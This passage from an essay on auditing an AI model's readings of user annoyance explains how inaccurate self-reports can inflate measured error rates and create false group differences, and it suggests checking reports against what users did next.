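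Users' own reports are the best available evidence of what they meant, but they can be wrong. People may politely deny being annoyed, or decide what they wanted only after seeing the reply. They also aren't fully consistent on survey questions. Hou and Wang cite a study by Park and colleagues in which participants repeated their earlier answers on 79.5 percent of items.

Suppose the assistant misreads 10 percent of users in every group, and the only options are "annoyed" and "not annoyed". If 10 percent of users misreport their mood, independently of the assistant's mistakes, the audit will show an error rate of 18 percent. In a group where 20 percent misreport, it will show 26 percent. The assistant would appear to misread the second group more often, even though it doesn't. Asking some users twice, with different wording, would show how consistent their reports are, though not whether they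 are true.

Misreports could also create the correlation the audit is meant to detect. If members of one group tend to hide their annoyance when asked, many annoyed people who write tersely will be recorded as contented. The model's simulations of contented users in that group will then seem too polite, and its correct readings of annoyance will count as mistakes. The developer should compare the reports with what users did next, such as repeating the request, correcting the assistant or leaving.
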